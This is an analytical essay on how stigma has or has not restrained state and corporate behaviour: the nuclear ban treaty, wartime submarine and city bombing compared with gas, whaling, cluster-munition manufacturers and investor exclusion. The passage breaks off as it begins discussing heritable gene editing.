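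The nuclear-armed states responded by portraying themselves as responsible and the states without the weapons as a danger to everyone. In March 2017, as negotiations on the ban began, Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, led a protest outside the hall. She said she wanted a world without nuclear weapons as much as anyone, but asked whether anyone believed North Korea would accept a ban. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said that they did not intend ever to join the treaty and that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. They and NATO also accused the ban's supporters of undermining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

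This is a polite form of counter-stigmatisation. Cuba took pride in its isolation, whereas the Western nuclear powers say they share the goal of disarmament and object only to the method, so they accept part of the norm while rejecting the label. The United States also lobbied against the treaty, which it would not have done if it were indifferent to the stigma. In 2016 it urged its NATO allies to vote against opening negotiations, warning that a ban could make it harder for them to cooperate on nuclear defence. In October 2020, when the treaty was a few ratifications short of taking effect, the US government wrote to states that had joined, called their decision a "strategic error" and asked them to withdraw.

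### Arsenals and alliances after the ban

The world had roughly 15,000 nuclear warheads when Sauer and Reveraert wrote in 2018. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that there were about 12,200 at the beginning of 2025. The fall comes mostly from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired. China has been adding about a hundred a year, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

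Alliances have also moved towards relying more on nuclear weapons. Sweden voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it, and joined NATO in 2024 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia announced in 2023 that it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus. In 2025 France opened a discussion about extending its nuclear protection to other European countries, and Britain said it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs. Germany and Norway, both NATO members, observed the treaty's first two meetings but not the third, in March 2025.

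One might expect the stigma against nuclear weapons to be stronger in Japan than in any other US ally. Since 1967 its governments have promised not to own nuclear weapons, make them or let others bring them in. Kawasaki (2026) writes in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* that some Japanese now want to loosen the last promise in case the United States deploys a new nuclear cruise missile in East Asia. Kawasaki, who campaigns for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, sees this debate as part of a dangerous trend that the treaty's members have condemned.

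Campaigners for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons can point out that some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. The treaty's members also condemned all nuclear threats at their first meeting in June 2022, five months before the G20 used similar language. But the G20 was reacting to Putin's threats and did not condemn possession, so the episode strengthened the norm against using nuclear weapons but did not affect existing arsenals.

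The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Member states adopted a joint declaration in which they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join the treaty, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but postponed creating a trust fund to pay for it, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports.

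The Arms Control Association wants the treaty to succeed. In its statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but said it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to disarm. She asked the delegates to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze their forces and negotiate cuts. Those three states could do both without joining the treaty or accepting that their weapons are shameful.

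## Submarine warfare, city bombing and whaling: where stigma failed

Between the world wars, governments condemned poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. According to Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), Britain and Germany wanted limits on all three in 1939, although they considered all three militarily important. They never used gas on each other, but the limits on submarines collapsed within weeks and those on bombing within a year.

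Stigma against commercial whaling failed for other reasons. Decades of condemnation did not persuade Norway, Iceland or Japan that whaling was wrong, even though no country's survival depended on it and little money was at stake.

### Sinking merchant ships without warning

Under an old rule of naval war, a warship could stop and search an enemy merchant vessel, but could sink it only after seeing to the safety of the people on board. A cruiser could do this easily, but a submarine had no room for prisoners, and a single hidden gun could sink it whenever it surfaced. In February 1917 Germany ordered its submarines to attack ships around Britain without warning, and American anger helped bring the United States into the First World War.

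The main naval powers applied the old rule to submarines in a 1930 treaty and repeated it in the London Protocol of 1936, which Germany also accepted. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the passengers and crew were in a place of safety, and lifeboats on the open sea usually did not count as safe. A ship lost this protection if it persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Few submarines could meet these conditions, so the protocol nearly banned them from attacking merchant shipping. That suited Britain, which had the world's largest merchant fleet.

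Hitler at first told his captains to obey the rules. He hoped to avoid war with Britain and the United States, and he remembered how unrestricted attacks had hurt Germany in 1917. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine captain named Lemp torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* off Ireland, killing 112 people. Lemp said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro disputes this, writing that the ship had its lights on and was not zigzagging, that the evening was clear, and that Lemp had come close enough to see what it was.

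Germany denied sinking the *Athenia*, blamed Churchill, and replaced the incriminating page in the submarine's log. Later that month a naval staff officer suggested that captains could sink darkened ships in waters used only by the British, provided they wrote in their logs that they had mistaken them for warships. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, later testified that the navy never issued such an order. Germany's false denial shows that it feared disgrace, but this fear did more to make it falsify records than to restrain its attacks.

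Britain assumed that the attack on the *Athenia* was deliberate, and it armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and to ram them if they could. These defences were sensible, but they made merchant ships look less like civilian vessels, and German submariners cited these measures when they asked their superiors to lift the restrictions. By October Germany was largely attacking British merchant ships without limits. Britain did the same to German ships from the spring of 1940.

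On 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. This was not a response in kind, since Japanese submarines were mostly hunting warships. The historian Joel Holwitt has shown that American naval officers had been planning the step for months. Japan depended on imported oil, food and ore, and American submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage it lost. The United States had helped write the rule against such warfare and had gone to war in 1917 partly over the same conduct, but it abandoned the rule as soon as breaking it was useful.

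Those responsible for this faced few consequences. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had violated the protocol, but it did not base any of his sentence on the violation. The judges noted that Britain had ordered its own submarines to sink ships on sight in waters off Denmark and Norway, and that Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States fought the same way in the Pacific.

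### Bombing cities

The rule against bombing cities was never as clear as the one for submarines. In 1923 a commission of lawyers in The Hague drafted rules that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives, such as troops, arms factories and railways used by armies. Airmen were to leave an objective alone if they could not hit it without bombing the surrounding population indiscriminately. No government adopted the rules.

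People also disagreed about whether sparing civilians was the right standard. Some writers on air power argued that destroying cities would shorten a war, and others argued that fear of such destruction would prevent one.

On 1 September 1939 Roosevelt asked the governments at war, or about to be, to promise not to bomb civilians or "unfortified cities", provided their enemies also refrained. Britain and France agreed, and so did Hitler, whose aircraft were already bombing Polish towns. When German bombing set Warsaw on fire later that month, Germany maintained that the city was a legitimate target because Polish troops were defending it. Historians still disagree about whether Warsaw was a legitimate target, and about whether Rotterdam was one when German bombers attacked it on 14 May 1940.

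Britain and Germany nevertheless avoided bombing each other's cities for about nine months. On the night of 11 May 1940 British aircraft bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly without permission from London. On 15 May, the day after Germany bombed Rotterdam, the British cabinet approved a bombing campaign against German industry. Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had panicked under the pressure of the fighting in France, or that the British air force had acted on its own.

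Britain reacted differently when German bombers hit London by accident. On the night of 24 August, twelve bombers looking for factories and oil refineries east of the city flew too far, and their bombs killed four people. Hitler was furious, and the crews were sent to the infantry. The next day Churchill sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin. More raids followed, and on 7 September Germany began the mass bombing of London.

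Legro suspects that Churchill wanted an excuse to bomb Berlin. Such a small raid hardly looked like a deliberate decision to attack London, and in July Churchill had already asked to be ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September. But he wanted to be able to respond if Germany attacked London, and a leader who meant to keep to the limit might have made the same request. The episode does show that a limit offers little protection when it depends on how each side interprets the other's mistakes.

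Inaccurate bombing weakened the norm further. In August 1941 a British official, David Butt, compared aerial photographs with bomber crews' claims. Of the crews who reported attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Crews who could not find a factory at night could still find a city, and in February 1942 the air ministry told the bomber force to aim at the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Ministers kept assuring Parliament that the targets were military. American commanders began the war committed to precise attacks by day, but in March 1945 they burned down much of Tokyo, killing perhaps 100,000 people in one night.

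Governments could make most of these decisions without saying that killing civilians was acceptable. They could describe a city as defended, its workers as part of the war effort, or a raid as a reprisal. Because governments had not agreed exactly what the norm prohibited, they could keep invoking it while attacking the civilians it was meant to protect.

### Why gas was different

If unclear rules fail, the submarine rule should have lasted longest. Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, built a test around this puzzle. He scored the three norms on features that he could observe before the war, because calling a norm strong only after people obey it explains nothing:

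- *Specificity* is how clearly the rule defines what is forbidden and how well governments understand it.
- *Durability* is how long the rule has existed and how well it has survived challenges and violations.
- *Concordance* is how widely governments accept the rule in treaties and diplomacy, without attaching special conditions.

The submarine rule scored highest overall because it was precise and the relevant governments had reaffirmed it only three years before the war. The norm against gas came next. It was weaker because Italy had recently used gas in Ethiopia and many governments had reserved a right to retaliate. The norm against bombing cities came last. If strong norms produce restraint, submarine warfare should have been the most limited of the three, but governments abandoned its limits first.

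Legro's rival explanation is organisational culture, an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service trains for the methods it believes in, buys equipment for them and reads ambiguous events as reasons to use them. It neglects other methods and is quicker to forgive an enemy that appears to break the limits on their use.

| Method | Norm before the war | Place in military thinking | What happened |
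|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Strongest | Central to Germany's submarine force, marginal in Britain's navy | Germany abandoned limits in 1939, Britain in 1940 |
| Bombing of cities | Weakest | Central to Britain's air force, secondary in Germany's | Britain escalated first against the other's homeland |
| Gas | In between | Marginal in both countries | Neither side used it against the other |

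Several details support him. When news of the *Athenia* reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of his navy could not believe that a German submarine was responsible. Only Dönitz, who had trained the captains to be aggressive, thought it likely. Britain's air force had justified its independence from the army and navy by promising to win wars through bombing. The German air force ranked strategic bombing third, after destroying enemy aircraft and supporting the other services, and required its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range raids.

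The comparison also helps to rule out chance. Both sides faced similar confusion and pressure, so if accidents alone caused escalation, Germany should have answered the raid on Mönchengladbach much as Britain answered the raid on London. Fear of being struck first does not explain the escalation either, because no single raid in 1940 could have crippled either country, and both could wait to find out whether the other had made a mistake.

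Another of Legro's examples fits a legal explanation at least as well as his cultural one. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen*. The *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the protocol required, and a German aircraft then chased the submarine away. Legro attributes the captain's restraint to the culture of the British navy, which had little interest in attacking trade. But the captain wrote in his report that he considered himself "bound by international law", which his superiors had stressed at the start of the war.

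The United States fits the theory even less well. By Legro's own account, the US navy neglected the submarine between the wars, much as Britain's did, yet the country adopted unrestricted submarine warfare faster than Germany. Military advantage predicts that decision better than the navy's culture does.

The main criticism of Legro's test is that a norm can shape military culture, as Price and Tannenwald argued about armies' unreadiness for gas, so the two are not rival explanations. Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) cites evidence from two German specialists that international law was part of the reason Germany gave gas a low priority. Legro does not dismiss the norm against gas altogether, and he has a good answer to part of this criticism. The submarine rule was stronger on paper than the rule against gas, yet it did not stop Dönitz from building a force around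 breaking it. Stigma can probably shape a military's habits, but only if it arrives before they are fixed and the service has other things it would rather do.

His three measures may also miss what made gas shameful, because they assess how well governments had written and endorsed a rule, not how much the practice disgusted people. The submarine protocol regulated how captains used an accepted weapon, whereas the norm against gas condemned the weapon itself. The record of non-use later became a further reason to condemn gas. Price reports that speakers at a 1990 US Senate hearing on Iraq treated gas as especially reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it, though nobody in the room knew why he hadn't. The wartime record had the opposite effect for submarine warfare and city bombing, since the winners had used both and had little wish to call them crimes.

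### Whaling and the objectors

Governments created the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 treaty. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) calls the early commission a "whaling club", and its members went on depleting the large whales. During the 1970s, environmental groups made whales a symbol of what people were doing to nature, and many non-whaling countries joined the commission. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The treaty exempted any member that objected in time, and Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected.

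Condemnation of whaling worked best when the United States backed it with economic threats. American law threatened countries that undermined the International Whaling Commission with import bans and the loss of fishing rights in American waters. Sakaguchi (2013), in *The roles of activist NGOs in the development and transformation of IWC*, counts six countries that gave up whaling under this threat.

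Japan also gave way at first, agreeing to withdraw its objection because its fishing off Alaska was worth far more than its whaling. American environmental groups sued for sanctions anyway but narrowly lost in the Supreme Court in 1986. The United States was already reserving its waters for its own boats, however, and by the end of the decade Japan had lost the fishing rights it had made the concession to protect. The United States thereby lost most of its leverage. From 1987 Japan killed whales in the Antarctic under a clause that permits hunting for research, and it sold the meat.

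Norway kept its objection to the whaling moratorium but stopped commercial hunting after the 1987 season, then resumed in 1993. Its prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had chaired the United Nations commission that popularised sustainable development, and she defended the hunt as the sustainable use of a plentiful species. Environmental groups called for boycotts of Norwegian goods and of the 1994 Winter Olympics in Lillehammer. President Clinton found that Norway was undermining the International Whaling Commission but did not impose sanctions.

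Iceland did not object to the ban in 1982. It hunted whales for research until 1989, left the commission in 1992, and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006. All three countries thus found a way to continue whaling that they could defend as legal, so their critics had to argue that whaling was immoral rather than illegal.

### How condemnation became a point of pride

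Bailey (2008) argues that the norm against commercial whaling, which seemed to have won in 1986, never took hold partly because it was ambiguous. Some governments had voted for a pause until whale numbers recovered, while others thought that nobody should ever kill a whale for profit. This difference mattered once scientists judged that some populations, such as the minke whales off Norway, were large enough to hunt. The commission also still allowed indigenous peoples to hunt whales, including in Alaska, so it was not clear that killing whales was wrong in itself.

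Bailey also finds that no community of experts formed behind the norm. The commission's scientists spent years designing a cautious method for setting catch limits. In 1993 the chairman of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned because governments would not adopt the method his colleagues had unanimously recommended. The governments accepted it the next year but never used it to permit a hunt. Whaling countries could then say that their opponents had called for science and ignored it.

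The ban also conflicted with norms that its supporters accepted elsewhere, such as respect for other cultures and a country's right to manage its own resources. Japanese officials presented whale meat as part of the national diet and foreign criticism as cultural arrogance. Some coastal towns had hunted whales for centuries, but most Japanese families began eating whale meat during the food shortages after the Second World War, when it supplied nearly half of the country's meat. Few people eat it regularly now, but even those who don't can resent being told not to. Adler-Nissen calls this response counter-stigmatisation. It took little to sustain, because the industry employed at most a few hundred people.

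Campaigners' methods may have made this worse. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Shaming Fails* argues that "soft" shaming before the moratorium influenced Japanese policy fairly strongly, whereas the "hard" shaming that followed did not suit the country's political culture and changed neither public values nor policy. In the 2000s, for example, Sea Shepherd activists chased Japan's fleet around the Antarctic, and ships collided. But Japan had more to lose in the earlier period, because it still had fishing rights in American waters, so the softer tone may explain less of the difference.

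Moral condemnation also made it harder to reduce the number of whales killed. In 2010 the commission discussed a compromise that would have allowed limited hunting under international supervision in return for smaller catches, but members could not agree. Governments that had told their voters whaling was wrong found it hard to approve any, and the whaling countries saw little reason to accept tighter limits while others still treated them as offenders.

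In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not genuinely for scientific research. Japan cancelled that programme and began a smaller one the following year. In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow commercial hunting again, and Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters, and ended its Antarctic hunts.

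Campaigners had wanted Japan out of the Antarctic for decades, so they could claim a partial success. Leaving also saved Japan the cost of sending a subsidised fleet there for meat that was hard to sell, and outside the commission it could no longer use the research clause to hunt there. Japan's government did not say it had come to see whaling as shameful. In 2024 a Japanese company launched a new factory ship, the *Kangei Maru*, and Japan added fin whales to the species its whalers may hunt.

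### What shrank the industry

The number of large whales killed each year fell from more than 60,000 in the early 1960s to roughly 14,000 by the early 1980s, before the moratorium began. Whalers had hunted the most valuable species until too few were left to make the voyages profitable. Vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in margarine and soap, and petroleum products had replaced it in lamps and machinery. Britain sold its last Antarctic fleet in 1963, and Australia closed its last whaling station in 1978. Because of the same selection effect, many of the governments that voted for the ban gave up nothing.

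The objectors' catches are now small for similar reasons. In 2024 Norwegian boats killed a little over 400 minke whales from a quota of 1,157, because few crews still hunt and Norwegians buy little of the meat. Japan killed about 300 whales that year. The Japanese ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat in 1962 and now eat around 2,000 tonnes a year or less.

In Iceland, concern about animal suffering has recently had more effect than the moratorium. In June 2023 the government suspended the fin whale hunt until the end of August, after inspectors reported that some harpooned whales had taken a long time to die. This objection came from within Iceland and relied on the country's own animal welfare law, so it was harder to dismiss as foreign interference. But a caretaker government issued new five-year licences in December 2024. Hvalur, the only company still hunting fin whales there, kept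 its ships in port the following summer, which its chief executive, Kristján Loftsson, blamed on low prices in Japan.

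## Cluster munitions: manufacturers and investors

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to go off on landing and can kill people years later, as landmines do. In May 2008 more than 100 governments, led by Norway, adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans using, making, transferring or stockpiling these weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine have never joined. The treaty had 112 parties by September 2026, and none is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty, used them in the year to mid-2026.

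Companies in countries that have not joined the ban on cluster munitions are free to make them, but they need investors and customers abroad, many of them in countries that have joined. A company might therefore give in to stigma that its own government ignores. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions spread early on because governments wanted to be seen as leaders and campaigners praised those that led, and that shaming the laggards mattered less. Campaigners tried both praise and shaming on companies.

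### Textron's last cluster bomb

Textron, based in Rhode Island, makes Cessna aircraft, Bell helicopters and golf carts. Until 2017 it also made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb for destroying columns of tanks. The bomb releases ten canisters, and each canister throws out four discs that search for the heat of an engine and fire a slug of metal down at it. A disc that finds no target is designed to destroy itself. The convention exempts some target-seeking weapons, but only if they carry fewer than ten submunitions, and Textron's bomb carried forty.

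Textron supplied more than 7,900 of these bombs, mostly to the US Air Force, according to Stop Explosive Investments, a campaign against financing cluster munitions. The US government last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, and after that American manufacturers made them only for foreign orders, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. A 2008 policy allowed exports only of types that failed less than 1 per cent of the time. Abramson and Jensen (2016), in *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, note that Textron's was the only type that the US government said met this standard. Foreign buyers included India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

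Saudi Arabia used Textron's cluster munition in Yemen in 2015, and Human Rights Watch found discs there that had failed to separate from their canisters or explode. Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that its staff were also meeting Textron officials regularly to discuss the weapon. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. In June the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of blocking the transfers by law, with 40 Republicans in favor. In July Quakers and other peace activists protested outside the Textron plant in Wilmington, Massachusetts. On 30 August Textron announced that it would stop making the weapon.

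### Stigma or falling orders?

Textron gave no moral reason for its decision. In its *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to investors and regulators, the company cited "reduced orders" and said that "the current political environment" had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Its spokesman told AFP, in *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016), that the bomb was "smart, reliable" and complied fully with American law and policy. These statements suggest that Textron was neither ashamed of the weapon nor trying to appear so. Human Rights Watch (2016) still called the treaty "crucial" to the outcome "even if Textron will never admit it".

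Part of the fall in orders had nothing to do with stigma. The US Air Force already had thousands of these bombs, and its enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan had few tanks. But stigma did contribute to the loss of foreign sales. An American official explained the Saudi suspension by citing reports that the coalition had used cluster bombs near civilians, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production*. Yet ordinary bombs were killing far more civilians in Yemen, and the administration had approved the sale of $1.29 billion worth of them to Saudi Arabia only six months earlier. The administration singled out the weapon with the worst reputation, so stigma reduced Textron's orders through the decision of a government that had rejected the ban.

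Investors had been putting pressure on Textron for much longer. Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded the company in early 2009 because of the weapon, but Textron kept making it for seven more years. *Success for Cluster Munitions Divestment* (Conn, 2016) quotes a financial analyst who wrote after the announcement that the product had limited the "ownability" of Textron's shares among foreign funds, and that dropping it might open the shares to "most of Europe". Conn treats this as evidence that divestment works, but the timing suggests that exclusion only made the weapon less worth keeping, and that Textron did not stop production until the export orders were in doubt.

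The company did give up something it valued. In January 2018, on Textron's *TXT Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, its chief executive, Scott Donnelly, called the weapon "a great program for us". Sales had been about half their usual level in 2017 and would be zero in 2018. He added that Textron was bidding for other munitions contracts, so the episode had not deterred it from making weapons. Stopping did not restore its reputation at once either. In Textron's *2019 Proxy Statement* (2019), a shareholder still cited the criticism over Yemen as a reason to give shareholders more power over the board.

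### The mine suppliers of 1997

Two decades earlier, campaigners had tried to shame American companies over landmines. *Exposing the Source* (1997), a Human Rights Watch report, named 47 firms that had made anti-personnel mines, parts for them or the systems that scatter them. Human Rights Watch had written to each firm beforehand, asking it to promise to stay out of the business and warning of a "stigmatization campaign". Seventeen made the promise, seventeen refused in writing and thirteen sent no written reply. According to Multinational Monitor, 19 firms had made the promise by 1998.

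Motorola was the first to agree. A film crew in Cambodia had recorded a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese mine that contained a Motorola chip. The company investigated its exports, and in 1996 an internal audit confirmed that American mines contained its parts too. That July it promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling components for anti-personnel mines, and it sent its plants a 40-page compliance manual. It told employees that it had an obligation, and a "unique opportunity", to support the elimination of the weapon. Campaigners called it "the best kind of industry leader". This fits Petrova's account of governments, which she argues were motivated mainly by the wish to lead and the praise for leading. Several smaller firms then copied Motorola's wording. Petrova thinks this kind of imitation did not drive the early spread of the bans among governments.

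The companies gave up very little by making these promises. No American company earned a significant share of its income from mines, none appeared to be making mines at the time, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more before 2005. Many of the parts were ordinary electronic components, and a supplier that promised not to sell them "knowingly" could still lose track of where they went.

The refusals are more informative, because the companies gained so little by refusing. AAI, a defence contractor, wrote that it did not make mines and did not intend to, then asked Human Rights Watch to keep it off the list of firms renouncing them. Raytheon had sold the business that made its mine parts but said that it did not generally renounce lines of work. Alliant Techsystems had more at stake, because it had won $336 million in contracts for anti-personnel and anti-tank mines between 1985 and 1995.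 It replied that its self-destructing mines were not to blame and that campaigners should stigmatize governments that broke the law.

Most of the large companies that refused sold weapons to the Pentagon, and they may have worried that a public renunciation would offend their main customer. But Hughes Aircraft and Olin Ordnance, also military suppliers, agreed to stop. General Electric refused, although it was one of the best-known consumer brands in the world. It said only that it knew of no current sales to mine makers, and it would not discuss past sales. Its subsidiaries had sold an Italian firm enough plastic and rubber for 1.6 million anti-personnel mines.

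### How exclusion raises the cost of capital

A pension fund that wants to avoid cluster munitions usually pays a research firm to identify the companies involved. It then sells their shares and bonds and forbids its managers to buy more. Banks can also refuse to lend to these companies. By 2016 ten countries had laws against investing in producers, so some of these exclusions were legally required rather than a response to stigma. Exclusion normally applies to the whole company, so a fund that objected to Textron's cluster bomb also stopped investing in its aircraft and golf cart businesses.

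When a fund sells shares, the company loses no money, because another investor buys them. Any harm comes through the share price. Suppose that a fraction *q* of investors will not hold the shares. The others must then hold all of them, so each ends up with 1/(1 − *q*) times as many as before. They will take on the extra risk only for a higher expected return, and in a simple model the part of the return that pays for the company's own risk rises in proportion:

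*new premium = old premium ÷ (1 − q).*

If a fifth of investors refuse to invest, this premium rises by a quarter, which raises the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors. Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner developed this reasoning for polluting companies in a 2001 paper. They estimated that more than 20 per cent of investors would have to refuse before any polluter found it worthwhile to reform.

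Economists disagree about how large the effect is. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that American tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares had returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares, as expected if many investors shun them. Later studies attributed most of the difference to these companies' high profits. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argued in 2021 that exclusion barely matters, because the remaining investors can easily hold a little more of one company and a little less of similar ones. By their estimate, ethical investors would need to hold more than 80 per cent of all investable wealth to change a company's cost of capital by one percentage point.

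Even a tiny effect from exclusion could have mattered to Textron, because it would have fallen on the whole company, while the benefit came from one product. Textron Systems, the division that made the weapon, brought in $1.76 billion of the group's $13.79 billion revenue in 2016, according to Textron's annual report, the *10-K* (2017). The division also made drones and armoured vehicles. Textron reported that the division's other sales fell in 2017 as the weapon was phased out, and the size of the fall suggests that the weapon normally brought in around $200 million a year, or 1 to 2 per cent of group revenue. At the division's average margin, it would have earned a profit of about $20 million a year. Textron's shares were worth about $11 billion, so if exclusion raised the return that shareholders required by only 0.2 percentage points, it would have cost them about as much as the weapon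 earned.

This calculation is rough, and Textron was well placed to ignore its share price. It was buying back shares rather than selling new ones, and Donnelly described its debts as very light in Textron's *Q3 2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016). Exclusion does more damage to a company that needs to raise money.

### What the investor surveys count

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, has tracked the financing of cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Its cluster-munition totals combine shares and bonds with loans and other banking services over several years. The nuclear totals below cover only shares and bonds.

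| PAX survey | Financial institutions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions, 2016 | 158 | $28 billion |
| Cluster munitions, 2017 | 166 | $31 billion |
| Cluster munitions, 2018 | 88 | $9 billion |
| Nuclear weapons, 2024 | 287 | $477 billion |
| Nuclear weapons, 2025 | 260 | $514 billion |

The total fell in 2018 mostly because Textron and another American company, Orbital ATK, had stopped production and left the list, which didn't require their investors to sell any shares. The totals also count money for the whole company, most of which has nothing to do with cluster munitions. For 2012 to 2016, PAX counted nearly $12.5 billion from 49 institutions in Textron alone, more than the company's stock market value.

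The nuclear surveys have the same problem, since the companies on the list include Boeing and Airbus. Fewer institutions invested in the listed companies in 2025 than in 2024, but the value of their holdings rose, partly because arms makers' share prices were climbing. In 2022 PAX also found about a hundred institutions with policies limiting investment in nuclear weapons, though many had gaps.

It is hard to find a large contractor that has given up nuclear weapons work because of investors. General Dynamics, which builds missile submarines, has $28 billion in nuclear weapons contracts. A shareholder proposal published by PRI, *Human rights impact assessment at General Dynamics Corporation*, warned that Norway's fund had excluded the company and that others might follow. But a government that considers these submarines essential will pay whatever they cost, including a higher cost of capital.

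### Rearmament and the return of demand

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments wanted more weapons and investors became less willing to shun the companies that made them. In March 2025 Allianz Global Investors said that many of its sustainable funds could again invest in companies earning more than a tenth of their revenue from military equipment. It also relaxed its limits on nuclear weapons work for the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. UBS Asset Management dropped a similar limit on conventional arms makers. In November Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions by the country's sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed the rules.

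Cluster munitions mostly remained excluded from investment. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing "controversial" weapons in the EU's sustainable investment rules with "prohibited" weapons, a category that covers landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Investors seem to have found it easier to drop exclusions based only on disapproval than those also backed by a treaty that most European governments had joined.

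Governments outside the treaty felt freer to supply the weapons. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). President Biden called the decision difficult and said Ukraine was running out of ammunition. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions.

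When Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, it became the first country to quit a humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). At least 47 countries condemned the decision, a stronger response than the "regret" expressed over later departures from the Mine Ban Treaty, but no other state is reported to have reversed its policy as a result.

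Textron's exit did not end American demand. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) notes that Israel had said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. Handicap International sees signs that the United States plans to make cluster munitions itself again. Human Rights Watch found evidence of recent production in China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea.

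### Which companies gave way

The companies that stopped making cluster munitions while their governments stayed outside the treaty were all businesses for which the weapon was a small part of their work but made the rest of the company harder for investors to own. Like Textron, Singapore Technologies Engineering was a listed company with many other businesses, including aircraft maintenance, when it said in 2015 that it no longer made cluster munitions. Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate that also sold solar panels, gave up its cluster-munition business in 2020, after foreign investors' objections to it had become a problem for the group.

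Orbital ATK fits less well, since it was mainly an aerospace and defence company. It had inherited the military business of Alliant Techsystems, which refused to renounce mines in 1997. But Orbital ATK supplied parts for Textron's weapon, so it lost its customer when Textron stopped making it. Poongsan, another listed South Korean company, kept making cluster munitions. It makes ammunition and copper products, so arms are a much larger part of its business, and its main military customer faces North Korea across a fortified border. State-owned manufacturers in China and Russia do not need investment from European pension funds.

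Even a company that gives way to pressure may not take its product off the market. Hanwha moved its cluster munitions production into a smaller company, Korea Defense Industry, and sold its stake rather than shut the production line.

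## Gene-edited babies: a research practice under stigma

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of a sperm, egg or embryo that is then used to start a pregnancy. The child can carry the change in every cell, including those that make eggs or sperm, and may pass it to later generations. Gene therapy for patients already born alters only some of their cells, and their children do not inherit the change. Civilian researchers do heritable editing, and they need their colleagues' good opinion to get jobs, grants and publications. Professional disgrace should therefore deter them more than it deters armies from using mines or gas.

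The usual tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point. The cell then repairs the cut, sometimes by copying a corrected sequence that scientists supply. CRISPR can also cut in the wrong place, and the cell can repair the cut incorrectly. In embryos, some cells may take up the edit while others do not, a problem called mosaicism. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't be sure what the rest of the embryo contains.

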